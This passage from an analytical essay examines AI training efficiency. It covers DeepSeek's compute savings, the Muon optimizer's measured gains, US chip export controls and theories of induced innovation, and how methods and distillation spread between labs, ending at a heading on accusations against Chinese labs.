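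DeepSeek's rank also depends on which models are in the sample. Among the 61 larger models from major developers, DeepSeek is about 7x more efficient than Meta by the fitted effects, and OpenAI is about 4x more efficient than DeepSeek. That order is more plausible, but OpenAI's position depends on guesses about how much compute it used. The study is therefore poor evidence about DeepSeek in particular, but better evidence that labs differ a lot in efficiency. The 11.5x gap between Llama and V3 is probably a safer guide to the size of that difference than 61x, because both labs published their figures.

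### Muon, an improvement from outside the big labs

Muon is an optimizer, the rule that turns the error signal from each training step into changes to the model's parameters. Nearly all large language models had used a different optimizer, AdamW. In 2024, independent researchers began competing to train a small, 124-million-parameter copy of GPT-2 to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible. In about eight months they cut the time 14-fold, mostly by reducing the text the model needed from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion.

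Much of that gain came from adopting known methods, since the starting code was outdated. By one rough breakdown, a more modern architecture accounted for about 4x and a better balance between model size and data for 1.5x, leaving around 2x for less familiar changes. One of these was Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues developed for the contest.

AdamW adjusts the step for each parameter separately. Muon works on a whole matrix of parameters at once:

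1. It keeps a running total of recent gradients, which indicate how to change the parameters to reduce the error: Mₜ = βMₜ₋₁ + Gₜ
2. It splits this matrix into separate directions and their strengths, M = UΣVᵀ, and sets every strength to 1, which leaves O = UVᵀ.
3. It shrinks the old parameters slightly and takes a step: Wₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)Wₜ − ηO

If three directions have strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1, an unmodified step moves the parameters 100 times as far in the first direction as in the third. Muon moves them equally far in all three, so strong signals don't drown out weak ones. Splitting the matrix exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with a few rounds of matrix multiplication.

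Google researchers published Shampoo, an ancestor of Muon, in 2018. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a simplified Shampoo takes the same step as Muon. A rich lab had therefore published the main idea six years before Muon, in a form that required a lot of computation and could be unstable.

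The Chinese lab Moonshot was the first to show that Muon worked at scale. Its researchers added the shrinking term and adjusted the step size for each matrix, according to *MuonAll* (2025). They then trained Moonlight, a mixture of experts with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens and reported that Muon was about twice as efficient as AdamW. Moonshot later used a variant for Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. DeepSeek used Muon for most of its V4 model because training converged faster and was more stable, and *DeepSeek-V4* credits both Jordan's group and Moonshot. For V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek applied Muon to each attention head separately, which *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* says also helped in Zhipu's GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

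### How much does Muon save?

Careful retests in 2025 found smaller gains than Moonshot had. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) suspected that researchers had been comparing new optimizers with a badly tuned AdamW. They showed that changing only the learning rate in a popular training recipe could make AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, a gain as large as most of those reported for new optimizers.

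Wen and colleagues then tuned AdamW and ten alternatives thoroughly. No alternative was more than 1.4x as efficient as AdamW, and Muon's advantage shrank to about 1.1x at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, the model trained with Muon averaged 66.98 on a set of benchmarks, while the model trained with AdamW averaged 67.15. Their extrapolation suggested Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

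Another careful comparison, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), found that different optimizers, MARS and AdEMAMix, performed best. Wen and colleagues think the results differ mainly because the two teams processed different amounts of text per training step.

Qiu and colleagues explain why such results are so fragile. If the prediction error falls with compute as L ∝ C^(−0.05), then

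dC/C = −20 × dL/L

A 2% reduction in error is therefore equivalent to about 40% more compute, so a slightly wrong setting can create a false 1.4x gain or hide a real one. The best settings also change as models grow. When Qiu and colleagues adjusted them by rules suited to each optimizer, Muon stayed about 1.4x as efficient as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong rules, the advantage quickly disappeared.

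Later tests on larger models favour Muon. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Muon consistently beat AdamW when models with several billion parameters were trained on trillions of tokens at Nvidia. In *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026), a modified Muon matched AdamW on large mixture-of-experts models with about half the compute, though some of that gain came from the modification.

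These comparisons mostly count tokens or arithmetic, but Muon's extra calculations also take time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) found that Muon won all 20 comparisons on equal data, but that AdamW was ahead on language models when the researchers measured training time. Muon's calculations took up more than half of that time. However, the models were small and the code was a basic reference version, and Wen and colleagues say good code can keep the overhead below 10%. For large models, the original version of Muon seems likely to give a gain of 1.1x to 1.5x, with more from later refinements.

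### Was Muon an overlooked bargain?

Even a gain of that size would have been valuable to a rich lab. A 1.4x multiplier would have saved OpenAI about $137 million of the $480 million it spent on final training runs in 2024, and a 1.1x multiplier about $44 million. The contest runs that led to Muon took minutes on a single server. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had no equivalent, they had missed a cheap and profitable improvement, but nobody outside those labs knows whether they had one. A gain of that size is also well within what Christiano considered normal for a few good researchers.

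The expensive part was working out which of many promising ideas to trust. Wen and colleagues list ten new optimizers whose inventors reported gains of 1.4x to 3x, and none of those they tested came close to 2x. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pre-training, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A lab that ignored all ten papers would have missed Muon, but would also have avoided spending a lot on several that disappointed. Moonshot's main contribution was paying for a test of Muon large enough to convince others.

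Researchers have continued to find simple improvements to Muon. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte 2026), from the bank JPMorganChase, changed one line of the method so that the parameters shrink less as the learning rate falls. With this change, a model with 932 million parameters reached the same error in 29% fewer steps, a multiplier of about 1.4x, and the gain tended to grow with model size. A gain that large from one line of code would be hard to reconcile with an efficient research market if it held at the frontier, but Apte's largest model was smaller than the ones on which Wen and colleagues saw Muon's advantage fade. At least one well-funded lab, the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab, had also already used an equivalent rule to train its frontier-scale model Inkling.

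## Does a shortage of chips lead to better methods?

Muon began with independent researchers who had very little compute, and a Chinese lab was the first to show that it worked at scale. This fits a popular explanation of DeepSeek's success, that American export controls left it short of chips and so forced it to invent better methods. That explanation is right only if DeepSeek lacked something its rivals had, and if this led it to methods it would not otherwise have developed.

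### What the export controls allowed

The United States first placed broad limits on sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. In written testimony to Congress, the policy analyst Gregory Allen said the rule set thresholds for a chip's total processing power and the speed of its connections to other chips. To comply, Nvidia built the H800, slowing only the connections. A revised rule in October 2023 covered the H800 too, according to a timeline from Caixin Global (2025). That left the H20, which is weaker for training but still good for inference.

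American policy then changed direction several times. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in 2025 and relented three months later, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. The law firm Pillsbury describes the January 2026 rule on the H200, a more capable chip than the H100.

| Date | What changed | Best of these chips that Chinese labs could legally buy |
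|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US limits processing power and connection speed | H800 |
| October 2023 | The limits now cover the H800 | H20 |
| April 2025 | The US blocks the H20 | None |
| July 2025 | The US promises licences for the H20 | H20, with a licence |
| January 2026 | The US reviews H200 sales case by case, for a 25% fee | H200, with a licence |

DeepSeek trained V3 in late 2024 on chips that it could legally buy for about a year at most. The policy researchers Heim and Huang argued in January 2025 that real restrictions had begun only in October 2023. They expected the effects to take time, because Chinese labs were still using data centres from before the restrictions. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* also lists using other companies' chips among the channels still open to Chinese labs. V3 is therefore better evidence about working with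 slow connections than about working with very few chips.

### Was DeepSeek short of chips?

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, thought that a shortage of chips leads to better methods. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said that money had never been the problem, and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Zhao and colleagues gave a similar reason for connecting only about 2,000 chips in a network designed for 16,384.

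Amodei disagreed, writing that DeepSeek was not substantially more constrained than American AI companies and that the controls were not the main reason for its innovations. He credited the innovations to very talented engineers. He thought major American labs had only two or three times as many chips as DeepSeek, if reports that it had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation were correct.

These claims conflict less than they appear to, because Liang was comparing DeepSeek's chips with what it would have bought if it legally could, while Amodei was comparing them with what its rivals had. Amodei's comparison is more useful for explaining why DeepSeek's methods differed from those of American labs, since every lab wanted more chips. By his figures, DeepSeek had more than a tenth of its rivals' compute in early 2025, so it would not count as compute-poor.

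Liang's position seems to have hardened by 2026. Minutes of his meeting with investors leaked that July, and Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reported them in Yicai, a Chinese news outlet. According to the minutes, Liang blamed every difference in talent, models and applications on computing power. He said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. DeepSeek would therefore have had fewer than 10,000 before those deliveries, far below the earlier estimate of 50,000, though Liang may have counted only DeepSeek's chips and not High-Flyer's.

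Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the minutes. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepSeek paused its fundraising partly because Liang was frustrated by reports of what he had told investors, which suggests that at least some of the leak was genuine. But a founder raising money has a reason to say that his company lacks only chips. The minutes also give some reason to doubt that export controls had left DeepSeek badly short of chips. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang said that DeepSeek needed Huawei's chips less than its bigger competitors did, because it could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He also said that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if it spent all its new funding on compute, so money had become a problem too.

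### What economists expect from a shortage

In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the economist John Hicks argued that when one input becomes more expensive relative to others, firms look for inventions that use less of it, such as labour-saving machines when wages rise. Economists call this induced innovation, and it can happen without anybody having made a mistake. A firm with cheap labour has no use for an expensive labour-saving machine, and a lab with fast connections between its chips doesn't need complicated software to make up for slow connections.

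In the 1990s, the business scholar Michael Porter argued that strict, well-designed environmental rules can lead firms to discover improvements that more than repay the cost of complying. This claim, known as the Porter hypothesis, can hold only if firms overlook profitable improvements until a rule makes them look.

Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney objected in 1995 that profit-seeking firms would already have found such improvements. The logic is simple. A rule takes away some of a firm's options and adds none. If S is the set of methods a firm could use before the rule, and S′ is the smaller set it can use afterwards, then

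highest profit in S′ ≤ highest profit in S

Therefore, a firm that earns more under the rule must have failed to choose its best method before. Porter replied that this happens often, because managers have limited time and information.

This disagreement largely repeats the one between Yudkowsky and Christiano, with Palmer, Oates and Portney on the side of those who think the research market is efficient. Hicks's theory corresponds to the different-constraints explanation of DeepSeek's low costs, and Porter's to the missed-gains explanation. Labs with plenty of chips should therefore gain little from adopting DeepSeek's methods if Hicks's theory explains them, and a lot if Porter's does.

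But a weaker version of Porter's claim is consistent with the inequality. The controls could have left DeepSeek worse off, and it could still have found something of great value to American labs while struggling with them.

### Were the methods useful only on restricted chips?

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, made the best-known argument for the different-constraints explanation in January 2025. He wrote that all of DeepSeek's design decisions "only make sense if you are constrained to the H800". With H100s, he thought, DeepSeek would probably have used a larger cluster and far fewer optimisations. His main example was DeepSeek's decision to reserve some of each chip's processing units for communication. Hicks would predict this choice, because DeepSeek gave up 15% of its processing units, which it had in abundance, to save time on its slow connections.

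Thompson also wrote that American labs hadn't spent much time on optimisation because it was easier to keep buying better systems from Nvidia. This could support either theory. American labs lost nothing by ignoring the optimisations if they really make sense only on H800s, but were wasting money if the same work would have paid off on H100s.

Nvidia slowed the H800's links between neighbouring chips. It did not slow each chip's access to its own memory, though he describes the H800's weakness as a lack of memory bandwidth. Nor did it change the slower network that connects groups of eight chips, which was a major bottleneck in training V3. Meta's H100s had the same rated speed between groups as DeepSeek's chips, 400 gigabits per second.

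A rough estimate suggests that overlapping communication with calculation would also have sped up training on H100s. DeepSeek found that communication took about as long as calculation. If each takes one unit of time, doing one after the other takes two units and overlapping them perfectly takes one, a 2x speedup. The H100's links between neighbouring chips are 2.25 times as fast as the H800's. If every connection had been that much faster, communication would have taken 0.44 units, and overlapping would have reduced the total from 1.44 units to 1. An H100 owner training the same model would therefore have gained a speedup of between 1.4x and 2x, depending on which connections caused the delay, though the owner may already have had another way of overlapping the two.

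The table applies the same test to some of DeepSeek's other methods.

| Method | What it saves | Likely value with H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping each matrix on one chip | Traffic between neighbouring chips | Much lower |
| Sending each token to at most four groups of chips | Traffic between groups | About the same |
| Mixture of experts | Arithmetic | At least as high |
| Compressed key-value cache | Memory | About the same |
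| 8-bit numbers | Arithmetic, memory and traffic | Slightly lower |

Mixture of experts, V3's largest saving, is the hardest to reconcile with Thompson's argument, because it requires far more communication between chips than a dense model does. If DeepSeek had only been working around the H800's slow connections, it should have chosen a dense model, as Meta did. Instead it chose a design that relies heavily on those connections, then did a great deal of engineering to make this tolerable. Slow connections can't explain that choice, though a general shortage of chips could.

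So Thompson was right about some of the low-level engineering but not about the design as a whole. DeepSeek's largest saving would have helped a lab with better chips at least as much, and Google was already using the same general approach.

### Did Chinese researchers turn to efficiency?

The controls affected every Chinese lab, not only DeepSeek. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked for a wider response on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They counted forks (copies that developers make of someone else's project) in the five weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, the export controls of October 2022 and October 2023, and a further revision in December 2024.

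Around these events, forks of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project per week among developers in China, compared with 0.012 in the United States. The difference is about one extra fork per project every eight weeks. It was largest around the events that directly restricted access to chips.

However, Jin and colleagues guessed where developers were from the time of day. They counted every fork up to hour 17 as Chinese and every later one as American, so the Chinese group covers 18 of the 24 hours. If the times are in UTC, as GitHub's records usually are, those hours include the whole European working day and the morning in New York. If forks were spread evenly through the day, a worldwide rise would look three times as large in China as in the United States. The ratio they found is about twelve, so this error probably doesn't explain the whole result, but it could explain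 part of it.

The choice of events is also a problem. The CHIPS Act mainly subsidised American chipmaking and did not cut off China's supply. The five weeks after the December 2024 revision include the release of DeepSeek-V3, which would have interested Chinese developers regardless of American policy.

Jin and colleagues also counted AI papers on efficiency, including papers on compressing models, using less memory and running models on phones. Chinese output on these subjects grew relative to American output after the 2022 controls. For each subject, they measured

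(China now − US now) − (China in late 2022 − US in late 2022)

where each term is a number of contributions by authors. This doesn't separate a change in priorities from growth in Chinese AI research as a whole. Suppose that both countries start with 100 contributions on every subject, and that China's output then doubles while America's grows by half. The measure rises by 50 for efficiency, but it would rise by 50 for any other subject as well. Shares of each country's total output would have been a better guide.

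Jin and colleagues describe their results only as associations. Even without these problems, the results would show that Chinese developers paid more attention to open models and efficiency, not that they found better methods.

### How much compute does a discovery take?

A shortage of chips may also make discoveries harder, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates how much compute they need. The study lists 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the compute used in the experiments each original paper reported.

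Many of the 36 innovations took very little compute to develop. The paper that introduced the transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. V3's final run used about 80,000 times as much. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, which researchers could check without training a whole model. Barnett found that about half of the 36 could still have been developed if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s, or more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. He concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in China.

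That conclusion is probably too strong. Barnett counted only successful, published experiments, and acknowledges that failed attempts may have used much more compute. The count also leaves out most of the later work to show that an idea still helps in a large model, which took the most compute in Muon's case. Compute requirements have also grown about 2.5x a year among innovations that needed a significant amount. If that trend continues, the typical innovation of 2028 would need about 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of V3's final run.

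Only 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for V3 came from DeepSeek, and Barnett suspects that even this share is too high because labs tend to cite their own work. Since other people invented most of the methods behind V3, DeepSeek's shortage of chips can't have led to them.

### Some methods pay off only at scale

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides innovations into two kinds. Compute-independent ones help about equally at any scale, while compute-dependent ones help little or do harm in small models but become valuable in large ones. If most innovations were compute-independent, a lab with few chips could find and use them almost as well as any other lab.

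The researchers estimated compute multipliers from published results. The largest were for innovations they considered compute-dependent, such as the transformer (20x to 50x) and mixture of experts (7x to 11x). They estimated about 1.7x each for two compute-independent methods, layer normalisation (which keeps a model's internal numbers in a stable range) and rotary embeddings (a way of encoding the order of words). However, the 11x figure comes from comparing V3 with Llama, so it includes the effects of all the other differences between those models.

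They then trained small models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters and measured how many steps each method needed to match an ordinary model.

| Method | Multiplier at 50 million parameters | Multiplier at 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Both, plus a faster implementation of attention | 3.48x | 1.80x |
| Shared keys and values | 0.67x | 0.93x |
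| Sparse attention | 0.52x | 0.96x |

Sanderson and colleagues see this as support for their distinction, because the last two methods improved with scale. But the supposedly compute-independent gains shrank a lot when the model only doubled in size, so they may not be independent of compute. The figures for the last two methods are also doubtful, because both reached a lower error than the ordinary model at the larger size, which by the paper's own definition should give a multiplier of at least 1x. In any case, researchers designed those methods to make inference or the processing of long texts more efficient, so a short training test on a small model doesn't measure their main benefit.

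Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the effect of scale more thoroughly. They removed modern improvements from small language models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. The improvements they tested, including the switch to transformers from an older design called the LSTM, gave a combined gain of only 7.9x. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7x, so the improvements partly overlapped.

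A gain of less than 10x is very small compared with the 22,000x that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the difference by scale. Suppose the part of a model's error that training can remove falls with compute C in proportion to C^(−p) for a transformer and C^(−q) for an LSTM, where p is larger than q. The transformer's compute multiplier is then proportional to

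C^(1 − q/p)

The multiplier keeps growing as C grows. If q is three quarters of p, for example, using 10,000 times as much compute makes it ten times as large. The same invention is therefore worth far more to a lab that trains large models.

Extrapolating to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, they reconstructed the total gain like this:

352 (transformers) × 3.7 (a better balance of model size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

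The first two depend on scale and account for 88% of the total, measured in logarithms. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that labs with more compute have benefited more from algorithmic progress. They also think a shortage of compute makes scale-dependent improvements harder to discover, because an idea that would greatly improve a large model can look mediocre in a small one.

They extrapolate a long way from small models. The largest transformer in their scaling experiments had about 29 million parameters, and they say their results are sensitive to how quickly LSTMs improve with compute. They did not test mixture of experts, but assumed a constant 2x benefit based on other research. If that benefit grows with scale, as Sanderson and colleagues believe, the share of progress that depends on compute would be even higher.

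DeepSeek had enough compute to develop better methods and benefit from them. V3's final training run used about 250 times the 2023 compute level in this calculation, so it got nearly the full benefit of transformers. DeepSeek could also test some of its methods on models with about 230 billion parameters before using them in V3, which a university group or a lab with a few dozen chips could not have done. Heim and Huang similarly point out that DeepSeek ran Asia's first cluster of 10,000 A100 chips, and that it may have needed all that compute for trial and error before it could learn to use less.

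### Do labs with fewer chips take more risks?

Barnett mentions the possibility that "scarcity breeds creativity". A lab with enough chips to train a bigger version of last year's model has little reason to risk an unproven design. A lab with fewer chips would end up with a worse model if it did the same, so an unproven design may be its only chance of catching up. This would explain why Meta trained a dense model for stability while DeepSeek risked a mixture of experts.

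But a lab with fewer chips can test fewer ideas. Suppose that each new idea has a 1% chance of being a major improvement. A lab that can test 20 ideas has an 18% chance of finding at least one, while a lab that can test 200 has an 87% chance. Scarcity may encourage researchers to choose their experiments more carefully, but to match the larger lab, the smaller one would need ideas with a success rate of nearly 10%. For this reason, Sanderson and colleagues expect rich labs to find more of the compute-independent improvements too, especially as they automate the search.

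The history of DeepSeek's compressed attention doesn't fit the scarcity explanation very well either. Liang said in the 2024 interview that it began when a young researcher summarised how attention had been evolving and decided to design an alternative. DeepSeek then put a team on the idea for several months. The need to save memory may have helped the project win support, but DeepSeek's willingness to let junior staff follow their curiosity also helped. The leaked minutes describe a similar policy in 2026, which lets researchers spend about half their time on projects they choose, provided there is enough compute. If the minutes are accurate, a tighter shortage would leave less room for such ideas.

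The controls alone were evidently not enough to make a lab inventive. Other Chinese companies faced the same controls, but Liang's interviewer remarked in 2024 that most of them copied Llama's design. Liang thought this was reasonable for companies that wanted to release products quickly.

Liang also said at the time that the best Chinese labs needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same results. He attributed one doubling to weaker model designs and training, and the other to less efficient use of data. Liang was describing less efficient methods, though Heim and Huang cite his estimate as a shortage of compute. He thought Chinese methods were still clearly worse almost two years after the first controls.

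The minutes from July 2026 suggest a reversal. According to Zhang, DeepSeek believed it was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies but had achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of their computing power. If "comparable" means as good as the American models of 12 to 18 months earlier, ordinary progress explains at least part of the difference. If progress reduces the compute needed by 3x a year, it would fall by 3x to 5x over that time, so DeepSeek would still have been 4x to 7x more efficient than expected. At 10x a year, it would fall by 10x to 32x, so DeepSeek could be anywhere from 2x more efficient than expected to 1.6x less efficient.

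## How do gains pass from one lab to another, and how fast?

Others had already discovered most of the methods behind DeepSeek's models, and later labs could learn from DeepSeek. A lab can read a rival's papers and download its models. It can reconstruct a method after a rival has shown that it works, even if the rival keeps the details secret. It can also use distillation, which means training on text generated by a rival's model.

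All of these save money, but they help a compute-poor lab catch up only if they help it more than they help richer labs. One lab's advantage over another in effective compute is

(ratio of their compute) × (ratio of their efficiency)

If the leader has ten times as much compute as a follower and its methods are three times as efficient, its advantage is 30x. If the follower copies every method, the advantage falls to 10x, but copying can't reduce it further because the leader has the same methods.

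### Published methods and open weights

DeepSeek published its methods in unusual detail. The table shows when DeepSeek first described four of these methods and when another developer released a model that used each one, according to the developers' own papers and model files.

| Method | DeepSeek's publication | An early outside user | Delay | Later users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many small experts | January 2024 | Alibaba's Qwen1.5-MoE, March 2024 | 2 months | Qwen3, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5, Mistral Large 3 |
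| GRPO | February 2024 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math, September 2024 | 7 months | Qwen3, GLM-4.5 |
| Latent attention | May 2024 | MiniCPM3, a small Chinese model, September 2024 | 4 months | Kimi K2, Mistral Large 3, GLM-5 |
| Sparse attention | September 2025 | Zhipu's GLM-5, February 2026 | 5 months | – |

These delays include the time it takes to train and test a model, so the labs must have decided to use the methods earlier.

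Some labs copied nearly the whole design. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, closely follows V3, but has 384 experts to choose from in each layer instead of 256, and half as many attention heads. The French company Mistral also kept most of V3's design for Mistral Large 3 in December 2025, but used half as many experts and made each one twice as large. Mistral had earlier helped to popularise mixture of experts, so it was benefiting from DeepSeek's improvements to an approach that both had worked on. Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025), in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, trace the approach through Google's GShard in 2020 and Mistral's Mixtral in January 2024, and conclude that V3's architecture built on earlier work.

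Other labs were more selective. Qwen3, GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss all kept the older method of sharing keys and values between groups of heads instead of using latent attention. When Zhipu switched to latent attention for GLM-5, it first got worse results than with the older method. It had to change how it applied the Muon optimizer before Muon and latent attention worked well together.

Chinese labs were the first to use all four methods. This is consistent with the methods being most useful to labs with limited chips, but it is weak evidence because most of the labs that disclose their designs are Chinese. OpenAI's gpt-oss shows what OpenAI was willing to publish in August 2025, which may differ from what it used in its best models. Outsiders mostly can't see what closed labs adopt, and they don't know which of the methods in the table Google and Anthropic use, if any.

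Mertens and colleagues provide indirect evidence that methods spread only partly from one lab to another. In their data, differences between developers explain 14 to 34% of the variation in scores, while progress shared by all developers explains only 3 to 10%. However, the models they studied came out within two and a half years of one another, which limits how much shared progress could explain. The researchers also overstated the compute of mixture-of-experts models.

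Epoch AI doubts that published methods help compute-poor labs much more than compute-rich ones, since rich labs read the same papers. The exchange may even favour closed labs, which can use DeepSeek's methods without publishing their own. Open weights, by contrast, help people who could never afford to train such a model. They get a good model cheaply, but it doesn't make them serious competitors at the frontier.

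### Meta's change of design

Meta is the clearest public example of a compute-rich lab changing its approach. Llama 3.1 405B was a dense model, but Llama 4, released in April 2025, is a mixture of experts. Maverick, the larger of the two released versions, has 400 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them for each token. According to Meta's model card, Maverick took 2.38 million H100 hours to train, about a thirteenth of the 30.84 million for Llama 3.1 405B. Its base version still scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro in Meta's tests (62.9 to 61.6).

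At 3x a year, ordinary progress would explain a saving of 2.3x over the nine months between the two models, leaving 5.7x unexplained. This looks like the sharp fall in chip-hours that the missed-gains explanation predicts when a rich lab adopts a method, but Maverick also learned from Behemoth, a larger model that Meta was still training and never released. Behemoth used 288 billion parameters for each token, about 17 times as many as Maverick, and Maverick's chip-hours don't include those used to train Behemoth.

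It's also doubtful that Meta changed its design because of V3. Llama 4's training data ends in August 2024, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in January 2025 that a small version had already finished pre-training. Meta therefore probably chose a mixture of experts before V3 came out in late December 2024. DeepSeek's V2 paper or Mixtral could have influenced the choice, but Maverick's design is quite different from DeepSeek's. Maverick sends each token to only one of 128 experts, plus one shared expert, and has no latent attention. Meta's experience suggests that a rich lab could save a lot by giving up dense models, but it doesn't suggest that the lab needed DeepSeek to discover this.

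### Catching up with o1

With reasoning models, knowledge passed from a rich American lab to everyone else. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it revealed that it had used reinforcement learning and that the model did better when it reasoned for longer. It kept the details of its training method secret and hid the model's full reasoning from customers, so rivals knew that the approach worked but not exactly how to do it.

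DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model in November and the full R1 on 20 January 2025, four months after o1. Other Chinese labs were just as quick. Mercer and colleagues note that iFlytek launched a reasoning model on 15 January and that Moonshot released Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1. Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5% on AIME, compared with R1's 79.8%, even though Moonshot used a different algorithm. Three labs are unlikely to have reached this point independently in the same week, so o1 probably prompted all of them to try.

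American labs may have been faster still. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth, and finds believable, a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the idea within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If the rumour is true, Anthropic spent most of the five months between that announcement and the release of its first reasoning model, in February 2025, on something other than working out the basic method. A compute-rich lab would also have reconstructed o1 sooner than DeepSeek did, so this route wouldn't favour compute-poor labs.

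After DeepSeek published its method, researchers could reproduce part of it for very little money. On 25 January, five days after R1's release, a team at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology described a small version of R1-Zero. The team had applied reinforcement learning to a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, using only 8,000 mathematics problems. According to Mercer and colleagues, the model's AIME score rose from 16.7% to 33.3%, and its MATH score from 52.4% to 77.2%. The team used the older PPO algorithm, so DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm was evidently not essential. But Rulin Shao and colleagues later found that Qwen's mathematics models improve a lot even when rewarded at random, which suggests that the training partly brought out abilities the model already had.

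The same thing had happened with AlphaFold 2, which Yudkowsky used as an example of a secret that only DeepMind had. Epoch AI points out that a small academic team came fairly close to matching it within seven months, knowing only the broad outline of its design. The team's program scored 80.3% on a measure of structural accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2%, and used roughly half the compute. DeepMind's skill therefore gave it a lead of more than seven months, but outsiders could do much of the work once they knew it was possible.

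A lab that reconstructs a method still has to train a model with it. If that takes three months, the leader has three more months to improve. Epoch AI also cites a study of firms in general, which found that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3% when others working on similar technology spend 10% more on research. This result isn't directly comparable with a compute multiplier, but it gives little reason to think that reconstruction could make up for having a tenth of the compute.

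### How much distillation saves

DeepSeek itself published the best demonstration of distillation. It trained smaller models, including several from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, on the roughly 800,000 examples it had used to fine-tune R1, most of which were solved reasoning problems. Epoch AI estimates that these examples contained about 4 billion tokens, at roughly 5,000 tokens each. Alibaba had trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, about 4,500 times as many. The table gives Epoch AI's summary of the results. GPQA is a test of graduate-level science questions.

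| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model nearly matched R1 on MATH but scored far lower on science questions, which require more knowledge. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, without R1's examples, and it reached only 47.0% on AIME. Training the model to copy R1's reasoning worked much better.

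Strictly, distillation trains a smaller model to match the probabilities a larger one gives to every possible next token. Epoch AI describes the Qwen experiment this way, but DeepSeek's paper and Mercer and colleagues describe ordinary fine-tuning on written answers. Using written answers makes the experiment a better guide to what rivals could do, since a model's customers usually see only its text. However, DeepSeek could train on R1's complete reasoning, while OpenAI's customers did not have o1's.

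How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI found that the distilled Qwen models needed several times less pre-training compute to reach a given GPQA score, and orders of magnitude less to reach a given MATH score. For broader ability, it looked at Ai2's Olmo 3 and OpenAI's "mini" models. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of how it was trained. The mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do noticeably worse on some tests, especially those that require a lot of factual recall.

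Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a compute-poor lab needs several-fold, but not tenfold. If "several" means three to five, a 10x gap in compute would shrink to between 2x and 3.3x. Distillation helps followers more than leaders, unlike copying another lab's methods. A leading lab can distil its own large models into cheaper ones, but it has no stronger model to learn from.

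A follower can get only so far by copying a leading lab's models. The newest models also need large-scale reinforcement learning, so a follower still has to build and run the systems for that. And a leading lab can keep its strongest models to itself, so rivals can copy only weaker ones.

### The accusations against Chinese labs

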